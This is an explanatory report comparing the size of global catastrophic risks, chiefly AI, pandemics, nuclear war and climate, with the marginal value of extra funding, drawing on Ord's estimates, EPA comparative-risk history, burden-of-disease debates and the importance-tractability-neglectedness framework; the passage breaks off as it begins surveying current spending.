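# Is the largest catastrophic risk also the best one to work on? Risk size and the value of the next dollar

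## What is the difference between the largest risk and the best use of the next dollar?

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill a large part of humanity or damage civilisation beyond recovery. People who study such dangers mostly discuss four: nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Foundations, governments and people choosing a career have to decide how much money or time to give each one.

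The size claim is that AI poses the largest catastrophic risk. The marginal claim is that one more dollar, or one more researcher, does more good in AI safety work than in work on any other risk. AI safety work includes technical research, policy and field-building meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. People often treat the two claims as the same, or infer the marginal claim from the size claim without giving an argument. But the size claim can be true while the marginal claim is false, as a small invented example can show.

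Suppose two dangers, A and B, would each kill 100 million people if they came about. The expected deaths from each are that toll multiplied by the chance of the catastrophe. Work on A is well funded, while work on B has barely begun.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if nobody worked on it | 20% | 2.1% |
| Money already committed | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Chance of catastrophe given that money | 10% | 2% |
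| Expected deaths remaining | 10 million | 2 million |
| Cost so far per expected death averted | $100 | $200 |
| Chance after a further $10 million | 9.99% | 1.95% |
| Expected deaths averted by that $10 million | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost per expected death averted by that $10 million | $1,000 | $200 |

A is five times as large as B, and money spent on A has done twice as much good per dollar so far. Yet a donor would avert five times as many expected deaths by giving $10 million to B instead of A, because the billion dollars already spent on A has paid for the most productive work.

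The size of a risk is the probability of the catastrophe times how bad it would be, given the work already expected to be done against it. A's size is 10 million expected deaths, and B's is 2 million. Average value is the good done per unit of resources used so far. Marginal value is the good that one more unit would do on top of the resources already committed. Of the three, only marginal value can guide the donor's choice of where to send the $10 million.

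The size of a risk still affects the value of the next dollar. If the chance of catastrophe A turned out to be 20% even after the billion dollars, and the next $10 million removed the same small share of it, that money would avert 20,000 expected deaths instead of the 10,000 in the table. A would then be a better buy than before, but still worse than B. Size also limits the total good that spending can do. Work on B can't avert more than 2 million expected deaths, which matters to a donor with billions to spend but hardly at all to one with a thousand dollars.

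People use "the risk" for two quite different numbers. One is the chance of catastrophe if nobody acted, which is 20% for A. The other is the chance that remains after the work people have done or will predictably do, which is 10%. The words "given the work already expected" in the definition of size refer to the second number. The remaining risk is the relevant one for the next dollar, because the expected work will go ahead whatever the donor decides. The risk if nobody acted is used to calculate average value, as the starting point from which past work reduced the danger. Expected work includes future work, so a danger decades away that governments will very probably deal with as it approaches may be smaller than this year's budget for it suggests.

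### Ord's ranking

The best-known ranking of catastrophic risks by size is in *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. The book is about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Ord's best guesses at the chance of one over the next hundred years were 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (roughly, AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. These estimates allow for the efforts humanity would probably make as the dangers grew, so they measure size in the sense just given.

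This ranking treats all existential catastrophes as about equally bad, so their probabilities can stand in for size. AI is then a hundred times as large a risk as nuclear war and three times as large as engineered pandemics. A donor who accepts these figures should prefer AI to nuclear war unless the same money would remove a share of the nuclear risk more than a hundred times as great as the share of AI risk. That is a high bar, though budgets and prospects of progress can also differ by large factors. For pandemics, the share would only have to be more than three times as great. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reproduces Ord's warning that his numbers are meant to give only the right order of magnitude, and a factor of three is within that margin of error. Someone could therefore accept every number in the table and still be unsure whether AI or pandemics is the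 larger risk, let alone which is the better use of the next dollar.

The ranking also depends on which outcomes count as bad. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people but left a civilisation able to recover would not be an existential catastrophe, so it isn't counted in the 1 in 1,000 estimate. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord explained that the nuclear figure was low partly because scientists know of no way that an all-out war with present arsenals would lead to human extinction. Someone who ranks risks by expected deaths this century could well place nuclear war much higher.

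The talk covered what had changed since the book. Ord gave no new numbers, because the old ones were heavily rounded and none had moved very far, but did say which way the risks had moved. Climate risk was down. The world was no longer on the worst of the four standard emissions pathways and was heading for somewhere between the lowest two. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which cuts off some of the extreme cases where most of the existential risk lay. Ord noted that people had achieved the fall in risk from lower emissions, through efforts that kept emissions below what business as usual would have produced, whereas the climate's sensitivity had not changed and scientists had only learned that it was less alarming than they had feared. The average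 value of past work therefore counts the good done by avoiding emissions but not the better news about sensitivity.

Nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to lapse in February 2026, which would likely lead to a new arms race. Meanwhile, a foundation that had supplied nearly half the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction had left the field. Ord remarked that this could be an especially important time to work on nuclear risk, since people's efforts might determine whether stockpiles rose a lot or a little. His remark concerns the marginal value of work on the problem, which may have grown much more than the risk itself because funding had fallen at the same time.

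Ord found no clear overall direction in the risks from pandemics and AI. Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions, but it had also shown that several vaccines could be ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years. Language models were making it easier for would-be attackers to learn how to engineer pathogens. On AI, Ord thought the race among the largest technology companies was bad, the new interest from governments was good, and the shift from game-playing systems to language models was mixed. Two of his reasons for hope about language models were that they are not inherently agents and that their abilities might level off near the human range. Both fit the systems of early 2024 better than today's, so his assessment of AI may be out of date.

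### The EPA compares its problems

American environmental regulators faced the gap between a risk's size and the value of the next dollar in the 1980s, long before anyone ranked AI. According to *Comparative Risk*, an encyclopedia article, Lee Thomas, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked 75 of the agency's professionals in 1986 to examine 31 environmental problems. They compared the problems by the cancers they caused, other illness, ecological damage and what economists call welfare effects, such as hazy views and statues eroded by acid rain. Konisky describes their report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), as the first attempt by a federal agency to explicitly compare the risks from a set of environmental harms. The report made its sponsors nervous. Davies, in *Comparing Environmental Risks*, recalls that at a meeting in the administrator's office about how to distribute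 it, someone suggested giving it to Congress in a plain brown wrapper with no sign of who had written it.

The nervousness is easy to understand, because the staff concluded that the agency's priorities followed public opinion more closely than the staff's own estimates of risk. The staff judged indoor air pollution and global warming to be relatively high risks and contaminated waste sites to be relatively low ones. In opinion polls, the public ranked them the other way round.

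One obvious conclusion was that the agency should move its effort from the bottom of the list to the top. This advice became known as "worst things first", and Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding put the phrase, with a question mark, on the cover of a 1994 collection of papers about the dispute. EPA Journal (1991), the agency's own magazine, had already discussed whether Congress and the EPA should use comparative risk as their yardstick, and whether the science was good enough for it.

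There are two gaps between the 1987 ranking and "worst things first", and they match the distinctions above. The first is that the staff ranked the risks that remained with the agency's programmes in place. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, noted in its summary that some problems may have ranked low precisely because the agency was already working to control them. If so, a low rank is not evidence that the money spent on a problem was wasted, and the harm might return if the agency moved that money elsewhere.

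A problem at the top of the list may also be a poor use of the next dollar, because ranking problems by the damage they do doesn't show how much of that damage another dollar would remove. Indoor air pollution could be a large risk but a poor target for a federal regulator, because it arises inside millions of private homes. It could also be an excellent target, if some cheap change to stoves or building materials would deal with much of it. Its rank would be the same in both cases. The EPA staff's stated aim, as Konisky quotes it, was a ranking to serve as "one of several important bases" for setting priorities, but the slogan left out the other bases.

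The EPA also could not simply have followed the list, even if it had wanted to. In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, Morgenstern (1987) identified four obstacles: Congress had written many of the agency's priorities into law, politicians and the public pressed for others, the bureaucracy had its own habits, and the data were poor. Money that the law reserves for waste sites can't be spent on indoor air, even if the next dollar would do more good there.

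Later work partly separated the two questions. Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked the agency's outside scientific advisers to review the 1987 ranking. In a covering letter, the EPA Science Advisory Board (1990) described its task as comparing the risks again with newer data, examining strategies for reducing the major ones, and recommending better ways of comparing "risk reduction options". The resulting report, EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), has both "priorities" and "strategies" in its subtitle. Comparative-risk projects in the states built the separation into their procedure. In the type of project that *Comparative risk and public policy* describes, with Vermont as its example, participants rank the problems in a first phase and typically set priorities for action in a second.

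In Congress the argument moved towards costs. *Risk Analysis and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Environmental Regulations* (Schierow, 1994) describes proposals that would have made the EPA analyse the risks, costs and benefits of its planned regulations. Supporters wanted to use the results to design more efficient rules and to decide which problems deserved federal attention. People who favoured cost-benefit tests for all environmental protections came to use the 1987 EPA ranking against their opponents, although it ranked risks by size and didn't include the costs or benefits of reducing them.

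### Burden of disease

Health economists had a sharper version of the same dispute, and the two sides replied to each other in print. In 1992 the World Bank commissioned Christopher Murray of Harvard and Alan Lopez of the World Health Organization to measure how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. Their unit was the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which adds the years of life people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness or disability, with the latter weighted by severity. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life, and the total across everyone affected is the disease's burden, which is the health economist's equivalent of the size of a risk.

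The first results, for 1990, surprised many health officials. Depression ranked fourth in the world, ahead of heart disease, stroke and tuberculosis, according to *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases* (Mathers, Ezzati and Lopez, 2007). Officials used to working from death statistics had hardly noticed it, because depression takes away years of healthy life but causes comparatively few deaths. Measuring the size of the problem brought it to their attention, but did not show what another million dollars for treating depression would achieve.

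The British health economist Alan Williams thought this omission was fatal. Williams (1999), in *Calculating the global burden of disease*, denied any link, in theory or in practice, between the total burden of a disease and our capacity to do something about it. Fox-Rushby (2002), in *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making*, quotes passages in which Williams contrasts thinking in "totals and averages" with thinking about "what can be done at the margin". He thought health planners lacked information about the margin, and that instead of measuring total burden, researchers should be collecting evidence on which treatments work, how well, and at what cost.

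Williams conceded that burden might have some bearing on where to spend research money, since nobody would want to devote vast sums to eliminating a disease that hardly contributes to ill health. The size of a problem sets a ceiling on what even complete success can be worth. But he took back much of this concession, because judging research by burden leaves out its cost and its chance of success. A cheap, successful programme against a minor disease can do more for a population's health than an expensive failure against a major one. Judging by burden also leaves out research with more modest aims than elimination, such as relieving symptoms or reducing the side-effects of drugs.

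Murray and Lopez (2000), in *Progress and directions in refining the Global Burden of Disease approach*, replied to Williams in the same journal. By Fox-Rushby's account, they had never treated burden as the sole input to decisions. They also said that evidence on the cost-effectiveness of health measures was scarce, so planners had to fall back on the estimates they had. Williams (2000), in *Comments on the response by Murray and Lopez*, answered that the scarcity was no excuse and that relying on those estimates could prolong it, because studies of burden would use up research money that could go to finding out which interventions work.

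Mooney and Wiseman agreed with Williams. In *Burden of disease and priority setting* (2000), they argued that setting priorities by burden would probably be both inefficient and unfair, and that calculating burden wasted the time of analysts, whom poor countries could least spare. This last objection was weaker in rich countries. Fox-Rushby notes that the whole exercise took no more than one or two person-years in Australia, although the people who ran it also wanted far more put into cost-effectiveness studies.

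Lopez returned to the question in 2007, with Mathers and Ezzati. They wrote that it was a misrepresentation to say burden studies were meant to set priorities on their own. Setting priorities, in their view, requires the size of health problems, the cost-effectiveness of the available measures, and considerations of equity and social value. They added that Williams's view had little credibility among policy makers, who want to know what is making their populations ill. This seems to miss Williams's complaint, which was that policy makers were asking for the wrong thing. But the rest of the reply comes close to conceding his main point, since by 2007 nobody in the exchange was arguing that a disease's priority follows from its burden.

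People still make this inference in practice. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, a 2026 paper that argues against funding research in proportion to burden, collects recent examples. It reports that Stuckler and colleagues found that the World Health Organization had given 87 per cent of its budget to infectious diseases, which made up less than 15 per cent of the global burden, and concluded that the budget was misaligned. The budget may have been misaligned, but the two percentages are not enough to show it, because a lopsided budget could be the right one if infectious diseases are much cheaper to prevent than cancers and heart disease.

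The Murray and Lopez defence deserves more sympathy when applied to catastrophic risks, because nobody can run a trial to see which projects avert an extinction. Size may then be the best available guide to marginal value, and it is a reasonable one when the risks differ in size by more than they plausibly differ in how much of each a dollar can remove. Size is also enough when a project would remove a whole problem, since the project is then worth the problem's full size. This is why, as Fox-Rushby observes, burden figures are useful to someone who means to eradicate a disease. Anyone who expects a single technical solution to end the danger from AI is to some extent in that position, but someone who expects slow, partial progress from many small projects has to ask Williams's question about the margin.

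### Four positions

The claim that AI is the largest risk is separate from the claim that AI safety work is the best use of the next dollar, so a person can accept both, either one alone, or neither. Many advocates of AI safety work accept both. People who reject both may think the danger from AI is remote, or that pandemics are a larger threat and a better place for the next dollar.

Someone can also consistently reject the size claim and accept the marginal one, though this is less common. They might judge an engineered pandemic more likely than an AI catastrophe (risk B in the invented example), yet believe that the next researcher should work on AI safety because it has so few people working on it and so many promising projects left to do.

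Some people accept that AI is the largest risk but doubt that it is the best use of the next dollar. For them, AI is like catastrophe A. They think the best AI projects may already have their funding, or nobody may know yet which work would lower the risk, while some smaller danger has a cheap remedy that no one is paying for. New evidence that AI is dangerous will not necessarily change their minds, because it raises the value of AI safety work in proportion to the risk, as doubling the chance of catastrophe A did, but can still leave it below the value of the alternative. The rest of this report is mainly about their arguments and the replies to them.

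## How is the value of one more dollar calculated?

In the example of risks A and B, the table showed what another $10 million would achieve. In practice, nobody can look up how much the next grant for AI safety work will lower the chance of a catastrophe, so people who compare problems usually estimate three other quantities and multiply them: how much good solving the problem would do, how much of the problem extra effort would solve, and how little effort it already receives.

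### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The method began as an informal checklist at GiveWell, an American charity evaluator. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Holden Karnofsky (2013) explained that GiveWell's new research project would look for the most promising causes instead of the best charities or projects, because its staff had found it very hard to judge a project without knowing the field around it. They planned to spend about 20 hours on each of many causes, asking what the problem was, what could be done about it and who else was working on it. They wanted causes with humanitarian significance, tractability and "room for more philanthropy". A year later, GiveWell's *Narrowing down U.S. policy areas* called these qualities importance, tractability and crowdedness.

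At this stage, GiveWell looked for causes that clearly stood out on one quality and did about as well as their rivals on the other two, rather than multiplying the three together. Its staff thought they could sort causes only roughly, and they admitted that the qualities overlapped. For instance, a newcomer has more reason to expect progress when existing efforts leave more gaps, so a cause's crowdedness affects its tractability.

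Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) arrived at the formal version while working on a separate question in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, which was how much research is worth when nobody knows how hard the problem is. In the simplest case the answer was kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, z is the total spent on the problem so far, and k measures how likely a given proportional increase in effort is to produce the solution. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that B, k and 1/z correspond to importance, tractability and neglectedness. He took the match as some evidence for the informal version because he had not been trying to reproduce it. The evidence is fairly weak, since his model already assumes that a dollar's chance of success falls in proportion to past spending.

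80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide for people choosing careers, uses definitions that the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry traces to Cotton-Barratt's work in late 2014. (The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find the uses of money and time that do the most good.) Each factor is a ratio:

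| Factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Tractability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

When the three factors are multiplied, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel, because each appears once on the top and once on the bottom. This leaves good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value.

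Suppose a disease will kill a million people and donors spend $50 million on preventing it. Solving 1% of the problem would save 10,000 lives. If a 1% increase in spending solves 0.1% of the problem, it saves 1,000 lives. That increase costs $500,000, so saving each life costs $500.

80,000 Hours measures tractability, which it calls solvability, by the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. It previously scored this factor by qualitative judgement, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. A doubling is easier to imagine than a 1% increase, but it is much larger than one extra dollar. To estimate the value of that dollar from the effect of a doubling, we need to know how quickly returns fall as spending rises.

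### Logarithmic returns

The three ratios can't settle this, because they cancel out no matter how results depend on spending. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a 2025 post, points out that they are an instance of the chain rule from calculus and don't assume diminishing returns. The usual additional assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of resources achieves the same amount. Going from $10 million to $20 million then does as much good as going from $100 million to $200 million, which costs ten times as much.

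One argument for this concerns problems whose difficulty nobody knows. Cotton-Barratt's examples were building an economical fusion reactor and building a machine superintelligence. Someone with no idea whether such a problem needs a hundred more years of work or a hundred thousand might think a solution is as likely to come after 100 to 200 years of work as after 10,000 to 20,000. Each doubling of the total effort would then have the same chance of solving the problem.

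A different argument applies to whole fields, where people work on many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulties of these problems are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are as valuable as easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. There are then about as many problems needing 10 to 100 units of work as needing 100 to 1,000. Solving the second group yields about the same total benefit as solving the first but takes ten times as much work, so each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same benefit, and so does each doubling.

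This result holds even if researchers don't choose their problems well. Cotton-Barratt compared researchers who always take the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost, those who take the easiest first, and those who work on everything at once because they can't tell the problems apart. Returns were roughly logarithmic in each case. In one simulation of the last group, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the one before, the value of another unit of work fell to a quarter when total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, compared with a fifth if returns were exactly logarithmic. The approximation is worse near the beginning and end of a field, and it fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others.

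The evidence from real fields is suggestive at best. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) found support for logarithmic returns in data including drug approvals, quality of life and research progress. But *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring how research effort turns into new ideas, warns that poor data and badly specified models can make such estimates highly uncertain or unreliable. There is even less evidence for catastrophic risks, because nobody has a record of the catastrophes that were averted.

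Large funders don't always use a logarithmic curve either. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that grew out of Karnofsky's project and is now called Coefficient Giving, tends to treat returns to grants as logarithmic, but in 2021 used a curve for GiveWell on which returns diminish more slowly. A tenfold larger budget cuts the value of the next dollar to a tenth on a logarithmic curve, but only to about 42% on the curve used for GiveWell.

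### The break-even test

Let r be the size of a risk, S the present budget for reducing it, and d the share of r that a doubling of S would remove. If returns are logarithmic, raising the budget from S to X removes

r · d · log₂(X/S)

of the risk. This is zero when X equals S, and r·d when X is twice S, as it should be. The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve at the present budget. Since log₂(X/S) is the same as ln(X/S)/ln 2, and the slope of ln X is 1/X, the result is

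reduction in risk from the next dollar ≈ r · d / (S · ln 2)

The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so the next dollar achieves about 1.44 times r·d/S, the average per dollar over the coming doubling. This is because returns fall as spending grows, and the last dollar of the doubling achieves half as much as the first.

In a comparison of two risks, ln 2 appears on both sides and drops out. AI is then the better buy only if

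(r of AI ÷ r of the other risk) × (d of AI ÷ d of the other risk) > S of AI ÷ S of the other risk

An extra dollar does more good on AI than on the other risk only if AI's advantage in size times its advantage in tractability exceeds the ratio of AI's budget to the other risk's. If one risk is ten times as large as another, equally tractable and ten times as well funded, an extra dollar does no more good there than on the smaller risk.

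Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and the chance of some other, equally bad catastrophe is 1%. Doubling the money for AI would remove 2% of the AI risk, while doubling the money for the other problem would remove 4% of its risk. AI has a budget of $100 million and the other problem has $50 million. The AI risk is 10 times as large and half as tractable, which gives it a combined advantage of 5, while its budget is only twice as large. AI therefore passes the test, and a further million dollars does 2.5 times as much good there as it would for the other problem. It lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 0.0029 percentage points, compared with 0.0012 for the other catastrophe.

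If the AI budget grows while everything else stays the same, an extra dollar does equal good on either problem when that budget reaches $250 million. At $500 million, an extra dollar does twice as much good on the other problem, although AI is still by far the larger risk.

A factor of 2.5 is also small compared with the errors in the inputs. On 80,000 Hours' scale, three points correspond to a factor of about 30, and the organisation regards the choice between two problems as more of a close call if they are three points apart or less. Its scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but it thinks this gap is too large, partly because work on an unpromising problem can turn out to be unexpectedly useful. The test is therefore more useful for working out what someone would have to believe than for choosing between two serious candidates.

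Even S, which looks easy to measure, can mean different things. In Cotton-Barratt's simplest model, it is the total spent so far. In another, where other funders carry on regardless of what the donor does, it is the current annual budget. The two can give very different answers when fields have grown at different speeds. If two fields each spend $100 million a year, but one has been growing by 50% a year and the other by 5%, then by his formula the first has spent $300 million in total and the second $2.1 billion. Measured by total spending, the first field looks seven times more neglected than the second, even though their annual budgets are equal.

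Neither number is quite right for a danger that may arrive by a certain date. An extra dollar then makes the difference only if the solution needs slightly more than everyone would otherwise have spent by that date. The total spending expected by that date therefore matters most, and a fast-growing field looks crowded again. 80,000 Hours has no general method for accounting for future spending, but suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are today.

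The budget and the risk must also belong to the same problem. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to mistakes in quick estimates of this kind, warns that people sometimes define a problem broadly when they judge its importance and narrowly when they add up the spending. Someone who counts every way that AI could cause a catastrophe, but only the money for technical research, will make AI safety look more neglected than it is. Comparing the whole danger of nuclear war with only the money from private philanthropy is the same mistake.

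### Objections to neglectedness

A common mistake with the three factors is to count the budget twice. People estimate how much good another dollar would do, given the work already under way, and then rate the problem higher for being neglected. In the example of A and B, the 50,000 deaths averted by the next $10 million for B already reflected B's small budget, so a bonus for neglectedness would have counted it again. The formal version avoids this by measuring tractability per percentage increase, or per doubling, of the budget, so the budget's size is counted only once.

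That defence leads to another objection, that there is no reason to include middle terms that cancel. *Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising 80,000 Hours' method, jokes that one could equally well multiply and divide by dragons in Westeros. The essay is right about the algebra, but the terms have a practical use. People can count budgets, at least roughly, and may find it easier to guess the effect of doubling a budget than of adding one dollar. Where they can estimate the value of a dollar directly, they should. 80,000 Hours agrees that ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis is sensible where good data exist, and it developed its framework for work such as political advocacy and original research, where good data are mostly unavailable.

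The essay makes a better point about how people use neglectedness in practice. It criticizes 80,000 Hours' profile of climate change for listing the roughly $8 billion a year of direct US government spending as an argument against working on the problem. A large budget does lower the value of the next dollar if size and tractability stay the same. But larger problems tend to attract more money, and they can also absorb more before the good opportunities run out. Eight billion dollars is a lot for eliminating one parasitic disease but might be very little for rebuilding the world's energy system. Saying that climate change "isn't neglected" without discussing r or d is therefore incomplete, just as it is incomplete to say only that AI is the largest risk.

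#### New fields

Some causes may have too little money for the next dollar to do much, even though neglect is usually considered an advantage. *A cause can be too neglected*, a 2020 post by an animal-welfare researcher, gives the examples of fish used as bait and rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody works on either, so the first people to try would have to gather the basic knowledge themselves, start an organisation with no experienced staff, and persuade donors to care about a problem they had never heard of. Until this groundwork is done, each extra dollar can do more good than the one before.

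Readers of the post replied that the formula already allows for this, because a doubling that achieves nothing means low tractability. That is correct, but it doesn't much help someone estimate the tractability of a field with no history. The formula also fails if current spending is zero, because the percentage increase is then infinite. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that even an obscure problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Another reply was that the size of the donation matters. Set-up costs may use up a small grant but not a large one, so a large donor should consider what the whole grant would do rather than what its first dollar would do. According to the EA Forum, Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replaced neglectedness with a factor called leverage, which can also represent constant or rising returns.

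AI safety as a whole is no longer well described by this early stage of rising returns, though parts of it may still be. One commenter thought the field was still at that stage, since nobody was building anything like a dangerous AI and research papers could only lead to more research papers. That reason no longer holds, because researchers can now test their methods on advanced systems and the field has established organisations that new money can go to.

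#### Problems that pay off all at once

*Against neglectedness* also describes problems on which work achieves little until they are completely solved. It gives "friendly AI" as one possible example, because a 90% solution might be worth almost nothing if any flaw in a powerful system's goals could be fatal. The essay argues that if such a problem takes a fixed amount of work, every unit of that work is equally valuable and diminishing returns hardly matter.

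But dividing the credit equally gives the average value of the work, not the marginal value, which is the difference one more unit of work makes. If other people are going to finish the job anyway, an extra dollar makes them finish slightly sooner. Cotton-Barratt calculates that if the field is spending R dollars a year when it reaches the solution, the dollar brings the date forward by 1/R years. The dollar's effect is again inversely proportional to the budget, but now it is the budget in the year of success. If nobody knows how much work the problem needs, the argument from ignorance also applies, and each doubling of the total work has a similar chance of reaching the amount needed.

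The objection succeeds when people know roughly where the threshold is and that it is far away. In early 2020, doubling a Covid vaccine budget from $1 million to $2 million would have added almost nothing to the chance of protecting the world, because making and delivering billions of doses costs vastly more. Doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have raised that chance noticeably. The first million could still have been a good investment if it had persuaded governments to supply the rest, but its value would then have come from the money it attracted. Someone who thinks safe AI needs a huge and well-understood programme should likewise expect small increases in today's budget to achieve little unless they attract much more money.

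#### Why other funders stay away

A problem may lack money because people who have looked at it think it is hopeless. If all other funders were well informed and shared a donor's values, they would move money to the best opportunities until the next dollar did the same amount of good everywhere. A cause's small budget would then be no reason to give to it, and a cause with no money would probably not be worth funding.

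80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when a problem is neglected for bad reasons. It gives ageing as a doubtful case. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health in some way, but very few research institutes are devoted to preventing it, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard to solve. In the test's terms, ageing's small S may be evidence of a small d.

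The reply is that society is far from efficient at doing good, and that some problems are neglected for a known, bad reason, which is that most people and governments give little weight to future generations. A donor who cares about future generations many times more than the average person should therefore expect to find good opportunities that others have passed over. This is a decent reason to look at existential risks in general, but it gives little reason to favour AI over the others, since an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war that ended civilisation would harm future generations as much. To prefer AI because it is neglected, a donor needs a more specific reason why others have overlooked it.

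How strongly other funders' absence counts as evidence also depends on who they are. An ordinary charity's lack of interest in AI is weak evidence about the value of the work. A rejection by a foundation that shares the donor's values and has specialist staff who considered the project is much stronger evidence, unless they rejected it only because they ran out of money. Similarly, when the large foundation Ord mentioned left nuclear work, it created a gap for other donors. The value of filling that gap depends partly on whether the foundation left because it had found the work ineffective.

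#### Neglected solutions to crowded problems

A problem's total budget can also hide large differences in funding within it. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* points out that funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction of this on ways to feed people if a war blocked out the sun. A donor who rejected nuclear risk because of its total budget would never consider this neglected work.

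The post's other main example shows how easily this reasoning goes wrong. It says that only a few organisations work on preserving rainforests to slow climate change. A commenter replied that such natural solutions are among the best-funded areas of climate philanthropy. Another suspected that a neglected solution in a crowded field is more likely to be neglected for a good reason, because more people have had the chance to notice it.

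80,000 Hours concedes that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so malaria looks more pressing than global health. This matters to anyone who argues that the largest risk is the best one to fund. Comparing the average AI project with the best nuclear one, or the reverse, is unfair. A donor can fund the best available project in either area, and those projects may rank differently from the areas themselves.

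### Does tractability vary much?

The break-even test requires d, the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. If d were about the same for every problem, the test would reduce to comparing sizes and budgets. Thomas Kwa argued in a 2022 post, listed in the EA Forum's *Tractability* entry, that this is nearly true and that d falls within a hundredfold range for most problems.

A claim that one problem is 100 times more tractable than another is much stronger than it sounds. Kwa imagines someone who agrees that one cause is 300 times larger than another but would still give the smaller one a third as many resources, because it might be 100 times more tractable. If doubling the resources for a baseline problem gives a 10% chance of solving it, one doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable. Such opportunities are rare among large, neglected problems. A problem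 ten times less tractable would have a 1% chance per doubling, so reaching a 10% chance would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present resources. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than this. He argues that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have well over a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or of proving the Riemann hypothesis. Most problems should therefore have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved per doubling.

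Cotton-Barratt had given a mathematical reason to expect a narrow range. In his model, tractability is the chance of eventual success divided by the logarithm of how many times larger the effort might have to become, which changes slowly. In his fusion research example, spending is $5 billion a year, the benefits would be $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar then brings about $22 of benefit. If spending had to grow ten-thousandfold for the same 50% chance, fusion would need a hundred times as much total spending, but the benefit per extra dollar would only fall to about $11.

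Kwa's main assumptions are that returns are roughly logarithmic, the problem is solvable in principle, and people have some plan of attack. Physicists don't work on teleportation, for example, because it may be impossible and nobody would know where to begin. Cotton-Barratt's model has the same exceptions, since tractability can be close to zero if the problem is probably insoluble or certainly out of reach for a long time.

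The range also partly reflects selection, because it describes problems that people bother to analyse. They tend to drop the hopeless ones and define the rest so that a good part of each is unsolved but within reach. The claim is also about what to expect before learning much about a problem. Years of failed attempts by able people are evidence that a problem is harder than the baseline. Similarly, a student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematical problem and run out of ideas may have much less than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100.

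AI safety fits the assumptions only in part. Technical research on it looks like the kind of field that the logarithmic models describe, with many separate problems of unknown difficulty. But it is not known whether AI safety is solvable, even in principle, for systems much more capable than people. Researchers also disagree about how to approach it. At about the time Kwa wrote, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, saw no promising way to approach what it considered the core of the problem. Other researchers are more hopeful about methods they can test and improve on existing systems. People who share that hope can use Kwa's range as a starting point, but the pessimists' view matches one of the exceptions to it.

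Kwa's thousandfold increase would be impressive over a century, but AI safety work has to succeed before the danger arrives, and hiring more people can't speed up some of it. So doubling the money over two years may remove a smaller share of the risk than doubling it over twenty. The range also doesn't allow for spending that makes the danger worse, which would make d negative.

If AI safety does fall within the range, Kwa's argument favors it much more strongly over some causes than over others. On Ord's figures, AI is a hundred times as large an existential risk as nuclear war. Even if AI were at the bottom of the range and nuclear war at the top, the two would be equally good buys with equal budgets, and it would be strange for both to be at the extremes. But AI is only three times as large a risk as engineered pandemics. With equal budgets, pandemics would be the better buy if a doubling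 removed 10% of that risk and only 3% of the risk from AI. Both percentages are well within the range, so to choose between these two causes, a donor has to look at the particular work the money would fund.

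## How much is now spent on each risk?

The break-even test needs a budget for each risk. No one tracks all four budgets together, so the table below draws on organisations that count spending in different ways. Most of the AI figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of funders kept by a website where donors make grants in public. The pandemic figure comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a September post by the head of that work. For nuclear war, the newest total for private giving is in *Nuclear Weapons Policy* by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and runs a nuclear fund. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, a profile from about 2024, gives a guess at government spending and compares it with spending on pandemics and climate change.

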